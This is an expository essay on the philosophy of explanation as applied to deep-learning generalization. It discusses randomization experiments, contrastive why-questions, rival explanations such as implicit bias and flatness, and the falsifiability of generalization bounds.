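# What Would Count as a Causal Explanation of Deep Network Generalization

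## The generalization puzzle and three accounts of explanation

A deep neural network is a function that chains together many layers of simple units. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determines what the function does. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. A trained network is useful only if it also does well on examples outside the training set, an ability called generalization.

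Many image classifiers have far more weights than training examples. They could fit the training set in countless ways, including some that fail on new images, but the fit that training finds usually works on new images too. Researchers have offered at least four explanations and agree on none. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field has "no unified scientific framework" for why or how networks succeed. Choosing among the explanations depends partly on experiments and partly on what one thinks an explanation has to provide, which philosophers of science have disputed since the 1940s.

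### Learning from examples

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, illustrate learning with mangoes at the Groningen market. A buyer wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour, which runs from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Suppose she has already bought and tasted twenty. A very simple model gives each mango the score

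$$s = w_1 \cdot \text{colour} + w_2 \cdot \text{softness} + b$$

and predicts "good" when the score is positive. The three parameters $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ fix a straight line across the square of possible mangoes, with the supposedly good ones on one side.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the right answers. Suppose the target is 1 for a good mango and −1 for a bad one, the loss is the squared difference between score and target, and all three parameters start at zero. A good mango with colour 0.5 and softness 0.5 then gets a score of 0 and a loss of 1. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slopes are −1, −1 and −2, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameters become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The score rises to 0.3 and the loss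 falls to 0.49. The algorithm repeats this many times over all twenty mangoes. Networks with millions of parameters learn in the same way, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the data.

If the finished line puts one of the twenty mangoes on the wrong side, the training error is 5%. The test error is the error rate to expect on new mangoes, and the buyer can estimate it by tasting some that were not used in training. If she tastes twenty more and the model gets three wrong, the estimate is 15%. The generalization gap is test error minus training error, here an estimated ten percentage points. The comparison makes sense only if the new mangoes come from the same distribution as the old ones, for example from the same stalls in the same season.

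Unlike a straight line, a curve with enough free parameters can match any pattern of good and bad among twenty mangoes, so it will fit a hidden bruise or a tasting mistake as faithfully as the effect of ripeness. It overfits when it carries these accidents over to new fruit. Statistical learning theory makes this worry precise with a theorem about capacity, which is roughly the ability of a class of models to fit any labels at all. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, the theorem guarantees that training error will approximate test error, given enough examples and whatever the data distribution, exactly when the class has finite capacity. Smaller capacity gives a tighter guarantee, but a class that is too small underfits because even its best model predicts poorly. Textbooks therefore drew test error as a U-shaped curve against capacity and recommended regularization, a penalty on complexity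 that gives up some fit to the training data. A class without the guarantee may still generalize, but practitioners expected a model that could fit anything to overfit.

### The randomization experiments

Some researchers had noticed early on that networks violate this expectation; *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites work by Bartlett from 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues from 2014. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) then turned the observation into a problem for theory in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, formally published in 2017. Their paper borrows the randomization test from statistics, training the same network separately on real data and on a copy with random labels, then comparing the results.

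Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. The team trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are both convolutional networks and slide small filters across the image. They also trained two multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. These networks have between 24 and 35 weights per training image. The team also trained the full Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

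In one series of experiments, they replaced each label, with some probability, by a random class; at the extreme, every label was random. In another, they left the labels alone and scrambled the pixels, using either one fixed permutation for all images or a new one for each image. In a third, they replaced the images with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. They kept the training settings the same throughout. Without explicit regularizers, all the CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The other accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

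| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

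Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks memorized the random labels and learned nothing that helped on new images. They also fitted the scrambled pixels and the pure noise. When the team corrupted only some of the labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error climbed steadily towards 90%. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on the test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. The team had not tuned the settings for that run, and according to the paper, some tuning would probably have made the fit perfect.

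The classical account still fails when regularization is considered. Zhang and colleagues switched three standard regularizers on and off: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (which blanks out random units during training) and data augmentation (which adds cropped or recoloured copies of the images). Inception V3 scored 77.84% on the ImageNet test images with all three and 59.80% with none, which is still almost six hundred times the guessing rate. Regularizers also don't reliably prevent memorization, since the same network still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay.

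A short proof in the same paper makes the memorization less surprising. For any $n$ distinct examples with $d$ input numbers each, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the examples onto a line, where they form $n$ separate points. Each of $n$ hidden units has a threshold just below one of the points and outputs the distance above that threshold, or zero below it. The unit with the lowest threshold responds to every point, the next to all but the lowest, and so on. The $n$ output weights therefore solve a triangular system of equations with no zeros on its diagonal, which always has a solution. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

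What the result rules out is any explanation that infers a small generalization gap from the model class and the algorithm alone. Both stayed the same when the labels changed, so the inference would apply equally to the random-label run, where the gap was about 90 points. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, shows the failure directly:

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

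Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ can fit random labels. Each example $x_i$ gets a label $\sigma_i$ of 1 or −1 by coin flip, and the complexity is the agreement between those labels and the best-matching model $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$, averaged over many rounds of flips. A class that can fit any labels scores about 1, the maximum, and the resulting bound on test error is too loose to use. Uniform stability, which measures how much a learning algorithm's output can change when one training example changes, doesn't help either, because its definition doesn't depend on the labels.

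Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the effective capacity is not low even if SGD can reach only a small part of what the architecture could express. If the reachable set were simple, training error and test error would have to stay close together even on random labels. Test error on random labels cannot fall below chance, so training error would also be high, but the observed training error was close to zero.

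The architecture and the algorithm can still matter under this argument. When trained on the same true labels, the small Inception and the one-layer perceptron both reached 100% training accuracy, but the Inception got 85.75% of test images right and the perceptron 50.51%, so architecture affects how well a network generalizes. An explanation of generalization must also include the data, or the particular function that the algorithm selects given those data.

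*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay on the randomization experiments, describes "cautious optimism" among theorists in early 2016 that they would find a measure by which working networks are simple. It attributes the end of that optimism to the randomization results, though its author admits that the title exaggerates. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did", because simple linear models reproduce the same behaviour.

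### Four rival explanations

On the implicit-bias view, gradient descent itself determines which of the many interpolating solutions (settings of the weights that fit every training example) a network reaches, without any explicit penalty. This is provable for linear models. When SGD starts from zero, it changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training examples, and exactly one interpolating solution has that form, the one with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector).

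Advocates of flatness expect solutions at flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the training loss, to do better on new data than solutions at sharp minima, where small changes ruin the fit. They reason that the fit at a flat minimum cannot depend on precise weight values that encode accidents of the training set.

A third group holds that the bias exists before training starts. On this view, randomly drawn weights produce simple functions, meaning those a short program can compute, far more often than complex ones, so training tends to end at a simple function that fits the data. Wilson recommends combining a flexible set of functions with a "soft preference for simpler solutions", and thinks many kinds of model can do this.

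In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) explain generalization mainly by structure in the data. Brightness in natural images changes slowly within an object and abruptly at its edges, the statistics look the same at different resolutions, and groups of more than two pixels are correlated in ways that distinguish cats from dogs. On this view, networks succeed because they learn such features, and they should do badly on data that lack them.

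These rival positions partly overlap. Batterman and Woodward find it plausible that SGD favours low-norm functions, but they argue that this does not explain why such functions generalize, which they attribute to the smoothness of images. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a solution with a higher norm can generalize better. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform raised the norm to 390 and lowered the test error to 0.6%.

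### Three accounts of explanation

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that to explain a fact is to derive it from laws of nature and particular circumstances. For example, one can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's elevation and the laws of optics, and that derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But, as Valentino and Freitas (2022) point out in their survey, *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language*, one can just as validly derive the pole's height from the shadow's length, and nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. Later accounts therefore need to identify what the second derivation lacks.

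Interventionists, most prominently James Woodward, who co-wrote the paper on image statistics, hold that explanations give information people could use to manipulate and control things. Making the pole a metre taller lengthens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole unchanged. So the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse. An intervention here is a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable, though the exact conditions take some care to state.

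On the mechanist account, explaining a phenomenon requires describing the mechanism that produces it. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the best-known version in 2000, defining a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that together they produce the phenomenon. In the flagpole case, the sun emits light, the pole blocks some of it, and the ground behind the pole stays dark. On this account, someone who knew only that taller poles cast longer shadows, even from experiments with poles, would not yet have explained the shadow.

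Unificationists, first Michael Friedman in 1974 and then Philip Kitcher, hold that science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers both planets and falling stones once the masses and distances are filled in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes how Kitcher accounts for why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. We already derive the sizes of things, including artefacts, mountains and stars, from how they originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a template that derives heights from shadows would give us another pattern but no new conclusions. Replacing the existing template with it would let us derive much less, because many objects cast no usable shadow. Kitcher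 does not appeal to causes in this argument, and he thinks causal judgements come out of the search for unified theories.

All of them handle the flagpole case correctly, but they disagree about other cases. An astronomer can use Newtonian mechanics to derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. The two derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, so they look equally unified. But an interventionist will say that only the present positions cause and explain the future ones. A unificationist could accept that there is no such distinction in physics, but according to the encyclopedia, Kitcher cannot, because he claims to recover ordinary causal judgements.

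The randomization experiments can also divide the three accounts. An interventionist has reason to welcome them. Zhang and colleagues changed the labels, kept the network and training settings the same, and saw the small Inception's test accuracy drop from 85.75% to 9.78%, so the relation between images and labels makes a difference to generalization. A mechanist will object that nobody has yet learned which parts of the trained network do what. A unificationist might care more about a side result. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the CIFAR-10 labels exactly with a kernel method, which classifies a new image by its similarity to each training image and has no layers to train. Without regularization, it reached 46% test error, slightly better than either perceptron. An account that applies only to deep networks would have to treat the kernel method's similar performance as a coincidence.

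## The several questions in asking why deep networks generalize

Interventionists, mechanists and unificationists disagree about what an explanation must contain, but they all need a definite question, and "Why do deep networks generalize?" is ambiguous. One person may ask it because textbooks led her to expect overfitting, and another because a colleague's network does better than his. An answer that satisfies her could be useless to him. Philosophers who study why-questions handle this ambiguity by stating the alternatives the asker has in mind.

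### What a why-question asks

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he identifies each why-question with three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k,\ X,\ R \rangle, \qquad X = \{P_1, \dots, P_k, \dots\}$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact to explain. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and the asker assumes that only the topic is true. The relevance relation $R$ determines what sort of thing counts as an answer. Someone at a power station who asks "Why is this conductor warped?" may wonder why this conductor warped rather than another one, or why it warped rather than keeping its shape. She may also want to know about the events that led to the warping, about standing conditions such as a magnetic field, or about what the warped shape is for. Until she specifies these things, nobody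 can tell whether "because moisture condensed in a switch" is a good answer.

Van Fraassen grades an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He admits he has no formula for combining the three.

Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks which of an effect's many causes explain it. An Indian farmer may explain a famine there by citing the drought, while a World Health Organization official cites the government's failure to store enough food. Both name real causes, but on Lipton's view they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries with the same drought.

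This suggests a rule called the difference condition. An explanation of why P rather than Q, the foil, must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. The drought meets the condition when the foil is a year of normal rain, but not when it is a neighbouring country that also had no rain. The rule resembles John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of a controlled experiment. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and the effect occurs only where that one is present, then that one is a cause of the effect.

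Choosing a foil also keeps fixed whatever the two cases have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed. Lipton imagines a car that emits black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car running at all, and an owner who removed one of those might only disable the engine. She learns more by asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

Two of the problems Lipton leaves open matter for neural networks. The condition is easy to apply only when both cases actually exist, and it is unclear how to apply it when the cases differ in several ways at once.

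### Five contrasts

The table compares a network that does well on new data with five different foils. An explanation "could answer" a question if it cites something that can differ between the network and the foil. Experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation is true.

| Why does this network do well, rather than | What the two cases share | Could answer | Could not answer alone |
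|---|---|---|---|
| the same network after training on random labels? | Images, architecture, algorithm | Data structure | Implicit bias, flatness, simplicity prior |
| another interpolating solution? | Data, architecture | Implicit bias, flatness, simplicity prior | Data structure |
| a network with a different architecture? | Data, often the algorithm | Implicit bias, flatness or simplicity prior, if it varies with the architecture | Data structure |
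| overfitting, as classical theory suggested? | Nothing definite, because the foil never happened | All four | None |
| a slightly worse network? | Data, often the architecture | Implicit bias, flatness | Data structure, and the simplicity prior if the architecture is the same |

When the foil is another interpolating solution, image structure cannot explain the difference, because every candidate fits the same images. Gradient descent could be responsible if it steers training towards solutions that generalize. A simplicity prior could be responsible if most of the weights that fit the data compute simple functions, since training would then probably reach one of them whatever route it took. Flatness could matter if the solution training found is flatter than the others.

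The answer depends on which other solutions gradient descent's solutions are compared with. According to *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a blog post from about 2022, researchers know of mechanisms by which gradient descent picks solutions that generalize better than the worst ones. This is a weak claim, because the worst interpolating solutions might be so rare that no ordinary search would find them. It is harder to show that gradient descent's solutions generalize better than a typical interpolating solution. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that efforts to characterize an implicit bias towards smoother solutions had failed, and that there might be nothing to find. In the same article, Andrea Montanari of Stanford expected training to settle on solutions close to its random starting point, which "somehow" have a simplicity that helps them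 generalize. In his suggestion, generalization depends on both the starting weights and the algorithm's tendency to stay close to them.

In the randomization paper, the small Inception did far better on new images than the one-layer perceptron, although both fitted the true training labels perfectly. Both learned from the same photographs using SGD, so neither image structure, nor a bias that SGD has in every network, nor a universal preference for short programs can explain the difference. A simplicity explanation would have to count different functions as simple for different architectures. A flatness explanation would need a measure that is comparable across networks with different sets of weights.

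Convolution is the obvious candidate for what made the difference. Arthur Jacot, who helped develop a theory of very wide networks, pointed out in Communications of the ACM that a convolutional network's connections make it insensitive to an object's position in the picture. He added that building such properties into kernel methods, which don't learn features, improves them greatly. Convolution helps only because objects appear in different places in photographs, so a full answer has to include this fact about the data, even though the data are the same in both cases.

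If the foil is overfitting, there is no second network to compare. Lipton explains why such questions are hard. Suppose Johnson won a race and we ask what would have been different earlier if he had lost. He might have trained less, or a rival might have trained more, and the question doesn't specify which. Asking why Johnson won rather than Christie narrows the possibilities. Likewise, a network might have overfitted because its labels were random, because it was trained with another algorithm, or because it had a different architecture. Proponents of each of the four explanations can choose a different way the network might have overfitted, then claim to explain why it didn't. I suspect that people who ask why deep networks generalize without naming a foil usually mean "rather than overfit", which would partly explain why the four explanations look like rivals.

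The meaning of "generalizes" in that question is also unclear. The one-layer perceptron was five times as accurate as guessing on new images, but its generalization gap was almost 50 points. If "generalizes" means beating chance, the perceptron's performance needs explaining. If it means having a small gap, the perceptron overfit, and the question wrongly assumes that it generalized.

Part of a good answer is explaining why the expectation that networks with many parameters would overfit was wrong. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues increased the complexity of several kinds of model and found that test error peaked at about the point where the model could just fit every training example, then fell again as they added more parameters. This pattern, which they called double descent, also occurs in models other than neural networks. It shows that parameter count predicts overfitting poorly, but it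 doesn't explain what made any particular network do well.

A network can also be compared with a slightly worse one. Inception V3's ImageNet accuracy was 18 points lower without its regularizers. The regularizers explain that difference, but not why the network without them still did far better than guessing. If two networks differ only in SGD batch size, they have the same data, architecture and distribution of starting weights, so neither image structure nor any bias that exists before training can explain a difference in how well they generalize. The batch size could still have changed the implicit bias or the flatness of the minimum.

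The relevance relation matters here as well. Someone who only wants to choose the better of two networks can test both on held-out images. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that this measure is precise but "from the explanation perspective, it is essentially silent". *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* treats prediction and causal explanation as separate requests and answers them differently. It reports that researchers knew of many properties that correlate with generalization, but of none that had survived as a cause under every experimental condition.

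### What the random labels can and cannot explain

In the randomization experiments, only the network trained on true labels did better than guessing on new images. Features it shared with the network trained on random labels cannot explain this difference. These include the number of weights, the convolutional filters, SGD, the method of drawing the starting weights, and any preference for flat or simple solutions that results from them. The relation between images and labels did change between the two runs, so it can explain the difference.

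The shared factors may still have had an effect. In the example that opens Lipton's paper, a spark and the oxygen in the air are both necessary causes of a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Similarly, a lookup table that stores the label of every training image and guesses on all others would score 100% on the training set and about 10% on new images, with true labels or random ones. Changing the labels affects accuracy on new images only for a learner that can pick up the relation between images and labels. The randomization experiments held the learner fixed, so they give no estimate of how much its biases contributed.

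The two runs differed in more than their labels. They ended at different weights, and the solution for random labels may have been sharper or have computed a more complicated function. If it was sharper, sharpness would also meet the difference condition. Van Fraassen's third test for answers helps here. He describes a university that admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones, although each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most people. Once we know that Janet, one of the women rejected, applied to the history department, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, so the department "screens off" her sex as an explanation of her rejection.

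Random labels screen off sharpness from generalization in the same way. They carry no information about images outside the training set, so a learner that relies on them will on average do no better than guessing, however flat its solution is. Flatness could still explain differences in generalization among networks trained on true labels, which do carry that information.

Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, distinguishes this kind of comparison, which he calls a contrast of parallels, from an ordinary contrast class. The members of a contrast class exclude one another, as when one training run can end at only one setting of the weights. Training on true labels and training on random labels are two actual runs, each with its own alternatives. Gijsbers requires one generalization to account for both outcomes. If Smith developed paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones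 did not, the same rule about untreated syphilis has to explain both Smith's illness and Jones's health.

"SGD finds solutions that generalize" fails this requirement, because it is true of the run with true labels and false of the run with random labels. "SGD finds solutions that generalize when similar images tend to have the same label" at least has the right form, since true labels meet the condition and random labels don't. The claim may still be too crude, or false.

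### When explanations compete

Separating the contrasts removes some of the rivalry between explanations. Gijsbers discusses a theatregoer who saw Tom Stoppard's *Jumpers* rather than *Candide* because he prefers contemporary plays. His preference doesn't explain why he went out at all, and it doesn't have to, because someone who asks why he saw one play rather than the other can take for granted that he would see one of them. Similarly, someone who asks why training found these weights rather than other interpolating solutions may take for granted that the network fits the training set and that the images have structure.

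An advocate of implicit bias can accept everything Batterman and Woodward claim about the statistics of natural images. Gradient descent could explain why a network reached a low-norm solution rather than a high-norm one, while image statistics explain why the network does better on photographs than on noise. Batterman and Woodward object that a low-norm bias doesn't explain why low-norm functions suit images, but this objection applies only to advocates who claim that it does.

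Flatness and implicit bias can also be parts of one explanation. If SGD tends to reach flat minima, and flat minima do better on new data, then the first explains where training ended and the second explains why the resulting network generalizes. Both claims need evidence, but neither is a reason to doubt the other.

Explanations conflict when they give incompatible answers to the same question. For example, they can disagree about why training found a solution that generalizes instead of an interpolating solution that fails on new images. If gradient descent is the reason, a search that fits the training data without gradients should find failing solutions more often. The volume hypothesis, a version of the simplicity explanation, holds that solutions that generalize fill far more of weight space than those that don't, so nearly any search should avoid the failing ones. The two explanations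 can't both be the main reason for a given network and training set, and experiments that sample interpolating solutions can test them against each other.

Suppose somebody says that a sample of salt dissolved in water because a wizard had cast a dissolving spell on it. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, but so does all other salt. In Gijsbers's treatment of irrelevant information, the explanation fails because it implies a contrast between enchanted and ordinary salt that makes no difference to the outcome. Similarly, "The network generalizes because SGD trained it" implies a contrast between SGD and other ways of fitting the data. If networks trained in those other ways generalized equally well, this explanation would fail for the same reason.

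Two explanations can also compete when both cite something that differs between the cases. Suppose networks with flatter minima do better on new data, and so do networks that compute simpler functions. One could compare networks whose functions are equally simple but whose minima differ in flatness, then networks whose minima are equally flat but whose functions differ in simplicity. If test error differed only in the second comparison, simplicity would screen off flatness. The opposite result would favour flatness, and if test error differed in both comparisons, both properties might contribute.

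People may also disagree about the relevance relation, that is, about what sort of answer they want. An interventionist who welcomes the randomization experiments and a mechanist who wants to know about the network's parts can share a topic and a contrast class. Wanting a different sort of answer gives the mechanist no reason to reject what the experiments found.

### Two objections to contrasts

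The first objection is that not every explanation has a contrast. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, imagines a person who asks why a model made a prediction about her. If the model is a linear formula with a few variables, writing down the formula answers her completely, without any contrast. She might also ask which data about her went into the prediction. Räz counts the answer as a partial explanation, although the question has no "rather than" and isn't even a why-question.

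Räz also warns that a foil can exclude the fact that matters most. If the person asks what she would have to change about herself to get a different decision, she takes the model for granted, though perhaps someone should have used a different one. Similarly, years of comparing SGD with other algorithms on CIFAR-10 could leave CIFAR-10's own contribution to generalization unexamined.

Gijsbers replies that every plain why-question has an implicit foil. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can always mean "Why did Adam eat the apple rather than not eat it?", and reading it this way lets a single theory cover all cases. This saves the principle, but "rather than not" is the least informative foil. Applied to generalization, it brings back the vague question about overfitting, which all four explanations seem to fit.

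The linear formula is less of a problem. As Räz notes, a complete description of a model entails what it would have done with any other input, so someone who has one doesn't need to choose a foil. Nobody has a comparable account of generalization, and Räz agrees that it still lacks a satisfactory explanation. He suggests studying it through contrasts, by asking why networks perform well rather than overfit, and why they do badly in some cases, which might reveal the features of data that matter. So one can use contrasts here without holding that all explanations need them, and his warning is a good reason to try more than one foil.

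The second objection is that explanation becomes a matter of taste if the asker chooses the foil. Van Fraassen does make explanation depend on context, and he illustrates this with a story about a tower. By one account, the owner chose the tower's height so that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. The shadow's length then seems to explain the tower's height, the reverse of the flagpole case. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the owner's wish for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height.

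They also objected that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, so one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he can answer that current science doesn't recognize such a relation. But then his theory offers little help when scientists accept a result and disagree about whether it explains anything, which often happens with generalization. It seems better to keep his contrast classes and, like Lipton, require the answer to be a cause.

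With that requirement, interests affect which question someone asks, but the answer depends on the facts. Lipton's farmer and official want to know different things about the famine, but the farmer's explanation would be wrong if there had been no drought, and the official's would be wrong if the granaries had been full. Räz similarly distinguishes harmless context dependence from a radical kind in which the audience decides what counts as a correct answer. An engineer choosing a batch size and a hospital wondering whether a network will work on its scans will pick different foils, but for both of them, SGD cannot explain the difference between two runs that both used it.

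## Why experiments cannot falsify a valid but vacuous bound

Evidence that there was no drought would refute the farmer's explanation of the famine. Many proposed explanations of generalization are harder to refute because they are generalization bounds, theorems that set an upper limit on test error. No experiment can refute a theorem, and many of these theorems set limits so high that no measured test error could exceed them. Anyone who offers a bound as an explanation must therefore be claiming more than the theorem, and experiments can test only that further claim and the theorem's assumptions.

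### A simple bound

Suppose the learner chooses from a list of functions, such as all the settings of a network's weights that a computer can store. Before seeing any data, someone gives each function $h$ a number $P(h)$, and the numbers add up to at most 1. These numbers form the prior. They don't have to express anybody's beliefs, and any choice will do as long as nobody adjusts it after looking at the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of $n$ training examples, every function on the list satisfies

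$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R(h)$ is the test error, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error, $\delta$ is the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The square root is the complexity term, which is larger for functions with a smaller prior.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials. For one function chosen in advance, the chance that test error exceeds training error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. But a learner looks at the data before choosing a function, so it needs a guarantee that covers all the candidates at once, as *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains. To get one, we give each function $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$ of the acceptable chance of failure, $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$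 equal to that share and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the complexity term. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the chance that at least one function exceeds its limit is also at most $\delta$.

Suppose a network with one million 32-bit weights reaches zero training error on CIFAR-10, which has $n = 50{,}000$ training images, and let $\delta = 0.05$. The weights have $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and a uniform prior gives each the same probability, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 22.2 million. Dividing by $2n = 100{,}000$ and taking the square root gives 14.9, so the theorem guarantees that the test error is at most 1,490%. Bringing the bound below 100% would take more than eleven million training images.

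The same network can have a much lower bound under another prior. Suppose a fixed code describes functions as strings of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If a function with a $b$-bit description gets prior $2^{-b}$, the priors sum to at most 1. The complexity term then depends on the length of the trained network's shortest description in that code.

| Length of description | Complexity term ($n = 50{,}000$, $\delta = 0.05$) |
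|---|---|
| 8,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 166,000 bits | 1.07 |
| 32,000,000 bits | 14.9 |

Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. For all but a tiny fraction of possible labellings, a code fixed beforehand needs at least roughly that many bits to describe a network that fits the labels. So the limit exceeds 100% when the labels are random, but it may be far lower when they are true. Rademacher complexity is the same in both cases.

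### What a failed prediction would refute

Clare Lyle argued in *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* that a generalization bound "doesn't make falsifiable predictions", because its truth depends on whether its proof is correct. She probably wrote the post in 2022, since it counts seven years of papers from 2015.

She is right about the theorem. But researchers who use a bound to explain generalization also assume that the theorem applies to their data and claim that its complexity term identifies why the network does well. Experiments can provide evidence about both.

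No experiment can falsify an upper limit of 1,490% on a network's error rate, because error rates run from 0% to 100%. A network satisfies the limit whether it gets every test image right or every one wrong. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, measured a theory's content by what it rules out. The vacuous limit rules out no possible error rate, so finding that a network stays within it provides no evidence for anything.

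A limit of 24% does rule something out. Suppose the network with the 8,000-bit description fits its training set perfectly, then misclassifies 40% of 10,000 fresh images. Chance variation in a test set that large is about half a percentage point, too small to explain the gap. The training set may be one of the draws, at most 5% of them, for which the theorem allows the limit to fail. Or an assumption may be false. The training images may not be independent, the new images may come from a different distribution, or someone may have adjusted the code after seeing the data. None of these would refute the theorem, just as measuring a triangle's angles and getting a total of 190 degrees would point to a measurement error rather than a flaw in geometry.

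Repeating an experiment can help separate bad luck from a false assumption. If a hundred independently drawn training sets produced thirty violations, chance would be an implausible explanation. Independence of the examples is a substantial assumption. Sterkenburg notes that Peter Grünwald thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, while Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. If the 50,000 photographs turned out to be ten copies each of 5,000, the correct $n$ would be 5,000 and the limit would be 74%, so an error of 40% would not violate it.

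Sterkenburg also warns that the guarantee describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample, so it doesn't follow that a particular trained network has a 95% chance of satisfying its bound. To conclude that the network's test error is probably low, we need a further argument, such as that a high test error would mean something rare had happened.

Even when a bound's theorem is true and its assumptions hold, its complexity term may not identify why the network generalizes. If it does, changes in the term should, for instance, go with changes in test error, and researchers can check this even when the bound on error is 1,490%. Lyle allows that one can "shoehorn" the rankings of bounds into a testable theory, but adds that most bounds then do badly.

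Theoretical work on networks can make claims that experiments can test. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits mean-field theory and Tensor Programs, which both study very wide networks, with falsifiable predictions that held up in practice, though they address different questions from the generalization puzzle.

### Falsifiable theories and falsifiable model classes

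Learning theorists also apply a notion of falsifiability to classes of models. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning two labels to the points, some function in the class gives those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines shatter three mangoes that form a triangle when plotted by colour and softness, but no set of four. Tasting four mangoes can therefore refute the hypothesis that some straight line separates the good from the bad.

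Popper had proposed a measure, similar to the VC dimension, of how easily observations can refute a theory. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) compared the two in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* and found that they differ. Popper's dimension is the largest number of observations that can never refute the theory, wherever the points lie and however they are labelled. The VC dimension requires this for only one arrangement of that many points. If three mangoes lie in a row and only the middle one is bad, no straight line separates it from the other two. Three observations can therefore refute the straight-line model, which has a Popper dimension of 2 and a VC dimension of 3.

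The two-layer network in Zhang and colleagues' proof can fit any labels on its training set, so the class of functions it can compute is, in the learning theorist's sense, unfalsifiable by that set. Claims about the network's generalization can still be falsifiable. "Gradient descent finds the solutions that generalize" is a claim about which member of the class training selects, and experiments can test it. A single trained network is even easier to test, because it predicts a specific label for every new photograph.

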